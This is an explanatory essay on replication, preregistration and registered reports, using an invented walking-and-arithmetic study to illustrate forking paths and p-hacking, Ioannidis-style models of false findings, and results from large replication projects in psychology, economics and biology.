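# Replication and Registered Reports as Delayed Verification of Scientific Claims

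## How scientific claims are tested after publication and registered in advance

Delayed verification means accepting a claim provisionally and testing it later against independent evidence. Most of science works this way. A journal publishes a finding, other researchers cite it and build on it, and a direct test comes years later, if at all.

Two practices make later testing possible. Replication means testing a published claim again with new or existing data that the original study did not use. Advance commitment means fixing what to test, how to test it, and what would count as support before anyone knows the results. The number of untested claims may also soon grow. *TOP 2025*, a set of transparency guidelines for journals and funders, points to early evidence that people may be using AI to generate large numbers of papers from public datasets (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026).

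Peer review does not verify a paper's claims, because reviewers see only the finished report, which presents the analysis the researchers chose to show and omits any they ran and dropped. Reviewers do not normally rerun the numbers, and they collect no new data. The textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* also criticizes the timing of peer review, because reviewers already know the results, which can sway them, and their advice on a flawed design arrives after the researchers have spent months or years on it.

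### Three ways to check one study

An invented study can illustrate all the terms. A team tests whether a short walk helps children with arithmetic. It randomly assigns 40 of 80 ten-year-olds to take a ten-minute walk and the other 40 to sit and read, then gives them all a twenty-question test. The walkers average 13 correct answers and the readers 11.5 (p = 0.03). The team concludes in its paper that physical activity sharpens thinking.

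In a reproduction, a colleague asks for the data file and the code, runs the same analysis, and checks whether the results are again 13, 11.5 and 0.03. This catches typing errors and mislabelled columns, but not bad luck. If the better pupils happened to land in the walking group, the same numbers will come out every time.

She might instead keep the same 80 children and try other defensible analyses, such as leaving out four children who arrived late or adjusting for last term's marks. This checks robustness. If the gap disappears under half of the alternatives, the finding depended heavily on one choice. Replication needs fresh evidence, such as other children at another school, and it is the only one of these checks that removes the effect of the original team's luck.

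These definitions come from the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). Older papers don't always use the terms this way. The Center itself, an American nonprofit, ran several "Reproducibility projects" that were replications by these definitions, because they collected new data.

### How a chance result comes to look like a finding

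The p-value of 0.03 means that if walking made no difference, and if the team had chosen this one comparison before seeing any scores, about 3 in every 100 such studies would show a gap of at least 1.5 questions. It is not the probability that the claim is false. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value depends on both assumptions, and a reader of a published paper can seldom check whether the team chose the comparison in advance.

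Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the walk really raises children's scores by 1.5 questions on average, and the scores have a standard deviation of 3, a study of 80 children has only about a 60% chance of producing a significant result. To reach 90%, the team would need about 170 children.

Suppose twenty teams run the walking study and walking has no effect. On average, one team will get a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The other nineteen are less likely to write up their results, and journals are less likely to accept them. This is publication bias, the greater chance that positive results are submitted and published. The published literature is consistent with a strong bias. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that SCORE, a large American programme on the credibility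 of those fields, extracted every claim from 200 papers and estimated that 2,747 of the 3,066 claims (89.6%) were statistically significant. Either researchers nearly always test correct hypotheses with enough participants, or many null results go unpublished.

A single team can produce the same distortion. The walking team could keep the latecomers or drop them, count right answers or measure speed, adjust for earlier marks or not, and analyse all the children, only the girls or only the boys. These options alone give 24 specifications, or complete sets of analysis choices. Trying several and reporting only those that come out significant is p-hacking. If only the girls show an effect, and the team rewrites its introduction as if theory had predicted this all along, it is also HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known).

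Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a p-value can be wrong even when researchers neither misbehave nor try several analyses. They write the data as y, the whole set of analysis choices as φ, and the resulting test as T(y; φ). Researchers who preregister choose φ before they have y. Researchers who fish compute T for many values of φ and report the best one. Gelman and Loken think researchers usually compute T(y; φ(y)), meaning that they run one test but the data shaped their choice of it. The walking team looks at its scores, notices that the latecomers did oddly, sensibly drops them, and runs a single comparison. With other scores it would have kept them, just as sensibly. The team ran only one of 24 possible analyses, but its p-value is still wrong because a chance pattern could have led it to report a finding from any of them.

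Two studies published in the same psychology journal in the same year divided the menstrual cycle differently, and each found a statistically significant result. One reported that women at peak fertility, defined as days 6 to 14 of the cycle, were three times more likely to wear red or pink than women on all other days. The other, on voting and religion, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the remaining days. The clothing study reported an effect across all women, while the voting study reported opposite effects in single and married women. Each team could say that it had followed the literature.

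The researchers who ran the clothing study replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis and had a prior publication to prove it. Gelman and Loken believe them but say that this does not help, because a scientific hypothesis chosen in advance still leaves open which statistical hypothesis to test. "Fertility affects the colour of clothes" could be tested for red alone, pink alone, or red and pink together, and in students only or older women only.

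A p-value concerns data that did not occur, so it depends on what the researchers would have done with such data. Analyses they never ran therefore matter, though faulting researchers for them can seem unfair. The American Statistical Association said in 2016 that nobody can interpret a p-value without knowing how many analyses the researchers conducted, and which. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed and added that one must also know which analyses they would have conducted had the data been different. Researchers can concede the point and reply that they found what they found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with that reply, but the p-value then no longer supports the claim. The result becomes exploratory and still needs a test.

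Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, compares preregistration with three alternatives: a stricter significance threshold, sensitivity analyses (reporting how the result changes under other choices), and giving up the statistical framework in which the problem arises. Setting a stricter threshold requires counting the possible analysis paths, which is hard when some analyses would have been run only if the data had been different. Preregistration avoids this difficulty because it leaves only one path.

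### Preregistration and the pre-analysis plan

A preregistration is a time-stamped public record of hypotheses and methods that researchers make before they collect or analyse data. The walking team would open an entry in a registry (psychologists mostly use one called the Open Science Framework) and record its question, the two groups, the number of children and the primary outcome, which is the one measure used to judge the claim. The registry dates and locks the entry. The team then runs the study, reports the planned analysis, and labels everything else exploratory. This still leaves room for discovery, despite critics' complaints, because the team may look at girls and boys separately as much as it likes if it tells readers that the idea came afterwards.

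Once a study's registry entry is public, there is a record of the study even if its results are never published. This may be the most useful effect of registration, since researchers have been able to measure publication bias in medicine because registries listed trials that were never published. Registration also makes HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) detectable. But it does not get null results published, so readers can see that a study is missing without knowing what it found.

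A preregistration with too little detail also leaves the forking paths open. If the walking team registers only that it "will compare mathematical performance between groups", all 24 specifications remain available. A pre-analysis plan solves this by stating in detail which statistical analyses will be run, but a preregistration may or may not contain one. The team's plan would define the score as the number of right answers out of twenty, exclude any child who arrives more than five minutes late, name the test and the threshold, and specify what to do if the scores are badly skewed. The plan would make φ, Gelman and Loken's symbol for the analysis choices, a constant.

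A preregistered plan can still be poor, because nobody has reviewed it. A team can commit in good faith to a study with 80 children and 60% power, and a journal can still reject the paper for finding no effect. Someone also has to compare the plan with the paper. *Preregistration*, an online guide, advises editors to look for a time-stamped, read-only record, compare it with the paper if they have the resources, and expect deviations. In clinical trials, where registration is oldest, authors have switched their primary outcomes in papers published by leading medical journals, and some editors were reluctant to print letters pointing this out.

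"Preregistration" is also an ambiguous term. People have used it for a bare registry entry, a full protocol or an analysis plan, written at various times, sometimes after the data existed. Grant and colleagues therefore drop the term from their guidelines. They ask researchers to state which of the three documents they produced and when, relative to events such as enrolling the first participant or, for old data, gaining access to the data. Their strictest level requires an independent party to certify each document's timing and completeness.

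### The registered report, step by step

In a registered report, reviewers judge a study's plan before the results exist. The psychologist Christopher Chambers introduced the format at *Cortex*, a journal of psychology and neuroscience, in a short editorial titled *Registered Reports* (Chambers, 2013). *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) gives the fullest account of how the format works in practice.

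A Registered Report begins with Stage 1 review. Researchers submit an introduction, hypotheses, procedures, an analysis plan, a calculation of statistical power and any pilot data. *Cortex* asked for at least 90% power, so its reviewers would have asked the walking team to recruit another 90 children. They might also have asked whether walking or simply being outdoors would explain any effect, while the team could still easily add an indoor walk. Stage 1 review thus addresses low power and bad design, which registration alone does not. It typically delays the start of the research by several months, which is awkward for anyone on a short contract.

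If the reviewers are satisfied, the editor grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the approved plan and interpret the findings sensibly. This removes the journal's contribution to publication bias and most of the motive for p-hacking, since a significant result no longer improves the chance of publication at that journal. Editors can still be selective, but they make their choice before the results are known. Some journals judge the importance of the question at Stage 1, while *Cortex* requires only that it be scientifically valid.

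The authors then register the approved protocol and collect their data. Reviewers do not observe the study, so careless work remains possible, and the editor has already promised to publish the results. The plan therefore includes quality checks. The walking team, for example, might measure every child's pulse. If the walkers' pulses did not rise, the study did not test exercise, and the editor may refuse the paper. These checks must be independent of the main outcome, or the preference for positive results would again influence what gets published.

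At Stage 2 the authors submit the completed paper, which reports any exploratory analyses separately from the planned ones. Reviewers check that the authors followed the protocol and that the evidence supports the conclusions. They may not reopen the theory, hypotheses or methods, and the editor may not reject the paper over a new concern about any of these. The rule exists because people find flaws far more readily in studies whose results they dislike. However, it also means that a flaw missed at Stage 1 will usually be published and acknowledged in the discussion, unless the editor, authors and reviewers all agree that the error was severe. Rejection at this stage is rare, and in 2022 the rate was zero at the three journals where Chambers handled registered reports.

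Results-blind review, a variant of registered reports, helps distinguish the effects of hiding results from those of reviewing a study before it is run. The authors have already finished the study but hide the results from reviewers until after acceptance. Like a registered report, this removes the journal's bias towards positive results. But the authors have seen their data, so they can still p-hack and HARK, and the reviewers come too late to improve the design.

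Readers can check whether a study followed its plan only if they can see the plan. *Cortex* did not at first require authors to make accepted protocols public, and other journals copied its rules without adding that requirement. In 2018, only half of 70 adopting journals required it. By 2022, 87% of the 213 journals with published policies did. Chambers wrote in 2013 that Registered Reports would be "immune to publication bias" and would instantly prevent several common abuses. In 2022, he and Tzavella wrote that the format was not a panacea and did not suit purely exploratory work.

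### Where registration came from

The ideas behind registered reports are much older than the institutions that now support them. The logician Charles Peirce wrote in 1878 that a hypothesis should be put as a question before making the observations that test it, and in 1966 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed that journals judge research on its procedures alone. The first journal to act on this seems to have been the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which published what were in effect registered reports from 1976 until 1992, though mainstream science did not notice.

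Medicine adopted public registration separately, to deal with trials that went unreported. A 1997 US law first required it, the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and by 2005 an international committee of medical editors had made registration a condition of publication. These measures did not commit journals to publishing the results. Chambers joined the board of *Cortex* in October 2012 and immediately proposed a format that combined registration with a promise to publish. The publisher agreed in November, and in *Scientific publishing as it was meant to be*, Chambers (2013) announced a launch on 1 May 2013. Another journal, *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, had independently arrived at the same idea. By 2022, 295 journals offered registered reports.

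### Why a vague claim never becomes testable

All of this requires a claim definite enough to test. The walking paper concluded that physical activity sharpens thinking. Suppose that ten years later another team has adults cycle for half an hour, gives them a memory test and finds no difference. A defender could reasonably answer that cycling differs from walking, adults from children, and memory from arithmetic. But the same defender would have counted the study as support if the cyclists had done better.

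Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, base their definition on this asymmetry. They define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim, so a positive result must raise confidence in the claim and a negative result must lower it. Calling a study a replication therefore commits researchers in advance to taking both outcomes seriously. By that standard, the cycling study was not a replication, and neither are many of the studies that psychologists call "conceptual replications", in which a success is taken to confirm the theory but a failure is taken only to show its limits.

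Waiting for more data does not make a claim testable if it never specified which results would count against it. Anyone who sets that rule after seeing the results can choose one that gives the answer they prefer. Scheel (2022), in *Why most psychological research findings are not even wrong*, thinks that most claims in the psychological literature are so underspecified that attempts to test them are bound to fail. If so, this is a bigger problem than failed replications, because a claim can fail to replicate only if it is specific enough to be tested.

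A difference in conditions sometimes does explain a failed replication. Otto Loewi showed with frog hearts that nerves act on the heart by releasing a chemical, but he and others then failed to repeat the experiment. The original had used winter frogs and the repeats summer frogs, whose hearts respond differently. This explanation was precise enough to test because it implied that winter frogs would show the effect, and later tests supported the revised claim. The explanation that "cycling isn't walking" can't be tested this way until someone says which activities should work.

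When a theory is loose, replicators usually copy the original procedure as closely as they can. Nosek and Errington call this an interim solution, and it is workable. Years later, SCORE's teams tested specific statistical claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, and about half held up. Even then, someone has to decide what the original claim was. If a 2009 study of American political behaviour used President Obama as its stimulus, a repeat could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. The right choice depends on which features of the stimulus mattered to the claim, and these are often unclear from the original paper.

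The walking team could have settled such questions in a sentence or two. It might have written that a ten-minute walk just before a twenty-question arithmetic test raises ten-year-olds' scores, and that it would drop the claim if a study of 1,000 children found an average gain of less than half a question. That claim is narrower than "physical activity sharpens thinking", and a stranger could test it twenty years later without asking the team what it meant.

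## Statistical and economic models of checking and commitment

A claim stated that precisely can still be a false positive, a significant result where there is no effect. The chance of this depends on what share of the hypotheses tested in a field are true, which no single paper reports. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives a formula for this relationship.

### The share of positive findings that are true

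Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Its studies have 80% power, so they detect 80 of the 100 real effects. The other 900 hypotheses are false, but 5% of them, or 45, reach p < 0.05 by chance. The field now has 125 positive findings, of which 80 (64%) are true. The other 45 (36%) are false, even though nobody cheated. This share is higher than 5% because the 5% error rate applies to the 900 false hypotheses, not to the 125 positive findings.

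Ioannidis writes R for the number of true hypotheses per false one (here 100/900, or 1/9), α for the false positive rate and β for the chance of missing a real effect, so power is 1 − β. For every false hypothesis it tests, the field collects α false positives and (1 − β)R true ones. Therefore:

share true = (1 − β)R / [(1 − β)R + α]

A positive finding is more likely true than false when (1 − β)R is larger than α. With 80% power and α at 0.05, this requires only about 6% of the tested hypotheses to be true.

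If researchers analyse their data flexibly, so that 30% of false hypotheses come out significant, the 900 false hypotheses produce 270 false positives, and the share of significant findings that are true falls to 80 out of 350, or 23%. This figure is slightly too low, because flexible analysis also detects some real effects that a fixed analysis would have missed. Ioannidis allows for that with a bias term, u, the proportion of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as positive. A u of about 0.26 gives the same 30% false positive rate but raises the share of true findings to 24%.

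Bigger samples don't solve this problem. Even with 100% power and an α of zero, the share of true findings in the biased version cannot exceed R/(R + u), which here is 30%. Publication bias can do similar damage without any p-hacking. If ten honest teams test each of the 1,000 hypotheses and readers hear only that somebody found an effect, nearly all 100 true hypotheses will have a positive result, but so will about 361 of the false ones. Only 22% of the hypotheses with a positive result are true.

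The model also predicts how often findings will replicate. Suppose other teams repeat every positive study with 90% power and an analysis they fixed in advance. They will confirm 90% of the true findings and, by chance, 5% of the false ones.

| Hypotheses that are true | Analysis | True positives | False positives | Share true | Predicted replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fixed | 80 | 45 | 64% | 59% |
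| 10% | Flexible | 80 | 270 | 23% | 24% |
| 2% | Fixed | 16 | 49 | 25% | 26% |
| 50% | Fixed | 400 | 25 | 94% | 85% |
| 50% | Flexible | 400 | 150 | 73% | 67% |

A field that p-hacks can have almost the same replication rate as a field that uses fixed analyses but tests unlikely hypotheses, as the rows for 10% flexible and 2% fixed show. A low replication rate in a large project is therefore not enough to identify the cause. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, go further and argue that replication rates depend mainly on the base rate of true effects. The table partly supports this, but flexible analysis also has a large effect when true effects are uncommon.

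Ioannidis gives an extreme example from genetics, a search through 100,000 gene variants of which about ten really affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, the search finds six of them, along with about 5,000 false positives. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of published gene-disease associations in which only six of the 166 studied at least three times replicated consistently. They argue, more hopefully, that replication raises the share of findings that are true. In the worked example, 72 of the roughly 74 findings that replicate in the fixed-analysis field are true (97%). Even in the flexible field the figure is 84%, provided the replicators do not analyze their data flexibly.

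The dispute is over the model's inputs rather than its algebra. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that more claims are false than many people suppose. But they find the proof partly circular, because the model weakens the evidence from every study so much that none could make a strong case. Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answers that the probability of a finding being true ranges from 0.1% to 85% in his examples, and that it would probably stay below 50% for most small or non-randomized research even without bias. The critics have a point about the bias term, u, though, because its value is a guess and assuming a large one already limits how probable any finding can be.

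The model also sorts hypotheses into true and false. According to *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, this framework comes largely from the interpretation of medical diagnostic tests. A patient either has the disease or doesn't, but effects vary in size. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) notes that experimental treatments rarely have an effect of exactly zero, although the effect may be negligible. The percentages in the table are best read as illustrations of how power, error and the base rate trade off, not as measurements of any actual field.

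### How flexible analysis raises the error rate

A little flexibility is enough to reach a 30% false positive rate. When there is no effect, a single test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that twenty independent tests all find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

Real analyses of one dataset are not independent. The walking team's 24 specifications all use the same children, so their results tend to agree, and the error rate grows more slowly. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured the growth by simulation. They generated 15,000 random samples with no effect in them, starting from two groups of 20 people, and counted how often at least one of a set of ordinary analyses reached p < 0.05:

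| What the researcher is free to do | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| The choices about outcomes, sample size and gender together | 30.9% |
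| All four | 60.7% |

The 30% in the worked example is therefore the false-positive rate for a researcher who uses two outcome measures, one top-up of the sample and a gender variable. Using the extra condition as well raises the rate above 50%.

Looking at the data before deciding whether to collect more raises the false-positive rate, though many researchers think it harmless. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to having done so. In the simulations, a researcher who starts with 10 people per group and retests after adding one person to each group, stopping at significance or at 50 per group, gets a false positive 22% of the time. Each test is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result, and the researcher stops early only if it does.

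Simmons and colleagues also made the point with a real experiment. Twenty undergraduates listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.04). The report was truthful but left out the choices that had produced the result. The proposed remedy was mostly disclosure. Authors should list every measure and condition, and report results with and without exclusions and adjustments. Of the six rules for authors, only the one on when to stop collecting data requires a commitment in advance.

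An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step work, such as writing and running analysis code. It can try many more specifications than a person would, so the p-value it reports may need a much larger correction.

### What a fixed analysis guarantees

If a team chooses its analysis before seeing the data, and the test suits the data, it will get p < 0.05 at most 5% of the time when there is no effect. If the data influence the choice of analysis, this false positive rate can be higher, perhaps 8% or 60%.

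Precommitment restores the guarantee even if the team registers more than one analysis. The walking team could register all 24 specifications and count only p-values below 0.05/24, or about 0.002, as significant. This Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the analyses overlap. But with 170 children, it would reduce the power of each analysis from about 90% to a little over half, so choosing one primary analysis is usually better.

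In the worked example, precommitment lowers α from 30% to 5%, which raises the share of findings that are true from 23% to 64%. The share stays below 95% because precommitment does not change the number of true hypotheses.

The guarantee can also hold when the data suggested the analysis. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2026) uses the example of searching a DNA database for a match to a sample from a crime scene. The police start without a suspect, so the hypothesis comes from the data. Suppose the database holds a million people and the chance of a false match with any one of them is one in a billion. The chance of any false match in the whole search is then about one in a thousand. Searching 24 specifications at the 5% level does not keep the chance of a false positive low in this way.

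Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. In her view, severity is the reason to preregister, and it also explains when preregistration is unnecessary. Rubin (2025) traces a shift towards this argument. Earlier advocates mainly wanted to separate "confirmatory" from "exploratory" analyses, but Rubin notes that neither statistics nor philosophy of science has an agreed formal definition of the distinction.

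Schools of statistics disagree about whether severity matters once the data are in. Many Bayesians compare hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give the observed data, and that ratio is the same whether the researcher planned to stop at 50 participants or stopped because the result looked good. Mayo replies that stopping because the result looks good raises the chance of reaching that ratio by mistake, even if the ratio itself is unchanged. She sees a tension between popular calls for preregistration and any method whose conclusions don't depend on error rates. Bayesians can still have practical reasons to preregister, and one Bayesian has been among preregistration's most persistent defenders.

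### Whether preregistration can help a weak theory

*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi, Kellen, Navarro and colleagues, 2020), first circulated in 2019 as "Preregistration is redundant, at best", criticizes preregistration on the grounds that a test is informative about a theory only to the extent that the statistical model matches the theory, and in psychology the match is usually poor. If someone made a random guess about an experiment and it came true, nobody would think much of the "theory" behind it, and registering the guess beforehand would not improve it. A strong theory, on the other hand, dictates which comparisons to make, so the problem of choosing among many analyses hardly arises.

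They also reject the milder claim that writing a plan nudges researchers to think harder about their theories. A plan may prompt more thinking, but they see no reason why it should produce better thinking.

The Bayesian psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers (2019), in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, answered the paper sentence by sentence and agreed with much of it. He accepted that preregistration does not make up for weak theory and that registered work can be worthless. But he said the purpose of preregistration is to stop researchers from unknowingly biasing the analysis towards the result they want, and that the critics offer no other way to do this. An ideal Bayesian who assigned a probability to every possible hypothesis beforehand and then saw all the data would not need preregistration, but people cannot assign all those probabilities, and other researchers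 show them only selected data. Wagenmakers challenged the critics to name one theory in psychology that leaves no room for alternative analyses. He doubted that they could, because even astrophysicists, whose theories are far stronger, sometimes hide the data from the analyst.

BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics team, similarly replied that a theory would have to be extraordinarily strong to settle how to construct the outcome, what to do about missing data and which outliers to drop. Simmons and colleagues had already found that, in about 30 articles from one psychology journal, the cutoff for a reaction time that was "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. It is hard to imagine a theory of attention that specifies 2,000. BETA adds that its own trials test whether a government programme works, and that this question needs an unbiased answer even if nobody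 has a good theory of why it works.

In *Unpacking the Disagreement*, Donkin and Szollosi question whether protected statistics can establish a solid fact, rather than taking up the challenge to name a theory. Suppose a Bayesian test finds a strong correlation between two columns of an unlabelled dataset. The statistics imply that another sample from the same population would show it again, but researchers need a theory to know what the population is or which changes in conditions would make the correlation disappear. Donkin and Szollosi also defend explanations that researchers devise after seeing the results. Such an explanation usually has implications beyond the data that inspired it, which researchers can check against other existing observations. If after-the-fact explanations were untestable, every field would have an endless supply of good ones, but many advanced fields have none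 that fits all their observations.

This last argument is right, but it concerns data that played no part in forming the explanation. Such data can test the explanation even if they already existed, and Wagenmakers agrees. The dispute is about using the same data both to form a hypothesis and to compute a p-value for it, and the objection does not refute the arithmetic in that case.

The critics have a stronger case about priorities. In the first table, a field with better theory, where half the hypotheses are true, does better with flexible analysis (73% true) than a field with 10% true hypotheses does with fixed analysis (64%). Szollosi and Donkin (2021), in *Arrested Theory Development*, attribute psychology's replication problems to theories so adaptable that they can explain anything. Better theories would probably improve psychology more than better registration would. But researchers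 can already preregister, while nobody knows how to produce better theories on demand, and identifying the bad ones also requires tests that they can fail.

### Checking before publication or after

Replication takes effort, and most papers attract little interest. Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, therefore simulated a scientific community to ask whether scientists should replicate findings before publishing them or publish first and replicate only the findings that others care about.

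The simulated world is a grid of 100 possible experiments, each with a 9% chance of containing a real effect. Researchers run 100 experiments, choosing cells at random, with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. On average they get 11.75 significant results, of which 7.2 are true. Under the "private" policy, researchers replicate every significant result and publish only those that replicate successfully. Under the "public" policy, they publish all of them, and the community replicates those it finds interesting.

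The model represents interest in a finding as a random number of citations, drawn from a distribution fitted to 1,665 psychology articles published in 2014. Findings above the 90th percentile, about 23 citations, are likely candidates for replication. The cut-off is gradual, so a finding just below it still has some chance. Interest is unrelated to truth in the model, and Lewandowsky and Oberauer cite evidence that citations do not predict whether published findings replicate.

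Both policies identified the same number of true and interesting effects. The private policy needed about ten more experiments, or roughly 10% of the total effort, because it replicated many findings that interested nobody. The gap widened when a good theory guided the search, since this produced more significant results to replicate. With a perfect theory, the private policy took nearly 40% more effort, and when convincing null results also counted as findings, it took at least 50% more. The private policy remained less efficient when the false positive rate rose to 20%, when researchers added to their samples, and when there were no real effects to find. The difference disappears only if every finding is equally interesting.

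The public policy saves experiments in the model, but the model doesn't count the harm to anyone who believes a false finding before it is checked. In the model, 39% of the findings published under the public policy are false, and most of them are never replicated. About 4% of published findings would be false under the private policy. When the false positive rate is 20%, as in the simulation of p-hacking, about 72% of first publications under the public policy are false. The model also leaves out time. Lewandowsky and Oberauer took their citation counts in 2018, three to four years after the articles appeared, so by the time a finding has enough citations to seem worth checking, other researchers have already built on it.

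To address premature belief, they propose publishing unreplicated findings provisionally, with an open invitation to replicate and an embargo of perhaps a year on citation and media coverage. Successful replicators would become co-authors, and a failed replication would lead to a public withdrawal. A finding that nobody tried to replicate would enter the permanent record with a note saying so. Their efficiency argument depends on some arrangement like this, because journals currently publish unreplicated findings as if they were settled. However, citations could not signal interest in a finding during the embargo, so the community would need another way to choose what to check.

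When to check a finding also depends on who will use it. Davis-Stober and colleagues contrast two attitudes to the literature. People who treat it as a "Book of Truths" expect published claims to be reliable, while those who treat it as a "Book of Conversations" expect an exchange of ideas among specialists. For a vaccine that billions of people will receive, Davis-Stober and colleagues recommend the first attitude and expensive replication. Publishing before replication suits a finding that only other specialists will read, but it is much riskier when doctors or journalists will act on the finding at once.

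### Why rare, late checks deter little

Checks might also improve research by making researchers more careful beforehand. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how large this effect might be. Suppose a researcher gains 1 unit (a publication, perhaps a job) by p-hacking a result into significance, and loses 10 units if a later check exposes it. There is a 4% chance of a check, which would come eight years later, and the researcher discounts future losses at 10% a year.

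At a discount rate of 10% a year, a loss of 10 in eight years is equivalent to a loss of 10/1.1⁸, or about 4.7, today. Multiplying this by the 4% chance gives an expected loss of 0.19. The gain from p-hacking is 1, so the researcher still benefits on average from p-hacking, even though the penalty is ten times the gain.

Faster checks alone would not deter p-hacking, because even with an immediate check the expected loss would be 0.4, less than half the gain. With the eight-year delay, deterrence would require a 21% chance of being checked or a penalty of about 54. Penalties of that size are hard to justify, because a failed replication is weak evidence of misconduct. In the worked example where 10% of hypotheses are true, 41% of positive findings from honest researchers fail to replicate, compared with 76% from researchers who p-hack. If any failed replication brings the penalty, p-hacking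 raises the risk of failure by only 35 percentage points, and the extra expected loss falls from 0.19 to about 0.07.

The actual penalty for a finding that fails to replicate may be close to zero. Lewandowsky and Oberauer cite evidence that a published replication failure does not noticeably reduce a finding's citations. Few researchers have much reason to attempt a replication because, as Simmons and colleagues point out, prestigious journals seldom publish null findings or exact replications.

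Concentrating the checks would help in some cases. If the same number of replications went to the most interesting tenth of findings, each would have a 40% chance of being checked, and the expected loss would be 1.9. That would deter a researcher seeking attention, unless the gain from an attention-getting paper is also about twice as large, which is quite possible. There would be no deterrent for the other nine-tenths of findings.

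Reducing the gain from p-hacking is more promising, and a registered report does this through in-principle acceptance. If the gain were only 0.1, even the rare, late check in the example would outweigh it, as long as the penalty for exposure really were 10. A public analysis plan makes checking faster, because anyone can compare it with the paper on the day of publication instead of waiting eight years for new data. Both measures also reach researchers whom no penalty could deter, because many who take a forking path do not know they are doing it, as Gelman and Loken argued.

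## Large projects that repeated published studies with new data

The model in the previous section predicts replication rates from 24% to 85%, depending on how many of a field's hypotheses are true and how flexibly its researchers analyse their data. Measuring a real field's rate requires repeating a large sample of its studies. Two industrial laboratories tried this with landmark findings in cell biology and reported success in 11% and 25% of cases. They gave no details of the studies, methods or results, so outsiders could not tell why the other replications had failed.

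### One hundred psychology studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), a public project by psychologists, repeated 100 studies that three leading journals had published in 2008. To reduce the risk that teams would pick studies they expected to fail, the coordinators released articles in small batches, starting with the first 20 from each journal. They made 158 of the journals' 488 articles from that year available. Teams claimed 111 of these and finished 100 replications by the deadline. Many of the unclaimed studies needed specialized samples or equipment, such as macaques, people with autism or a brain scanner.

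Each team normally repeated the last experiment in its article and, before collecting any data, chose one key result to test. It asked the original authors for their materials and their comments on the plan, then registered the plan publicly.

Of the 100 original results, 97 were statistically significant. The replications had an average power of 92%, so if all 97 effects had been real and accurately estimated, about 89 should have been significant again. Only 35 (36%) were. The average effect size, measured as a correlation (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), fell from 0.40 to 0.20. The replications succeeded for 21 of 42 results in cognitive psychology and 14 of 55 in social psychology. Findings with stronger original evidence replicated more often, while the experience and expertise of the replicating team made little difference.

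### Economics, the Many Labs and laboratory biology

Economics had a higher replication rate, though the sample was small. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, and 11 (61%) replicated. The effects averaged two-thirds of their original size. In 2018, many of the same researchers published a project that repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times as large as the originals. Of these, 13 (62%) replicated, and the effects averaged about half their original size.

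The Many Labs projects repeated fewer findings but ran each one at many sites to see whether an effect depended on where it was tested. The first, in 2014, tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and ten replicated consistently. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) tested 28 findings on 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, and 15 (54%) replicated. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) tested ten effects, mostly on students at 20 universities, and three replicated. The organisers picked these effects by hand, and some were famous for being reliable, so the percentages are poor estimates for psychology as a whole. The projects are mainly useful for showing how much results varied between sites.

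Attempting replications proved harder in laboratory biology. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington et al., 2021) reports a plan to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, of which the team completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. No experiment was described in enough detail in its paper for the team to write a protocol without asking the original authors, some of whom did not help. In the experiments the team completed, the median effect was 85% smaller than the original. On a majority of five criteria, 40% of the positive effects replicated, as did 80% of the null results, which were far fewer.

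The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) drew its experiments from across Brazil's published research rather than from famous papers. Its laboratories ran 143 replications of 56 experiments that used a few common methods on rodents and cell lines. An independent committee accepted the replications of 47 experiments as valid. Between 15% and 45% of these experiments replicated, depending on the criterion, and the original effects were on average 60% larger than those in the replications.

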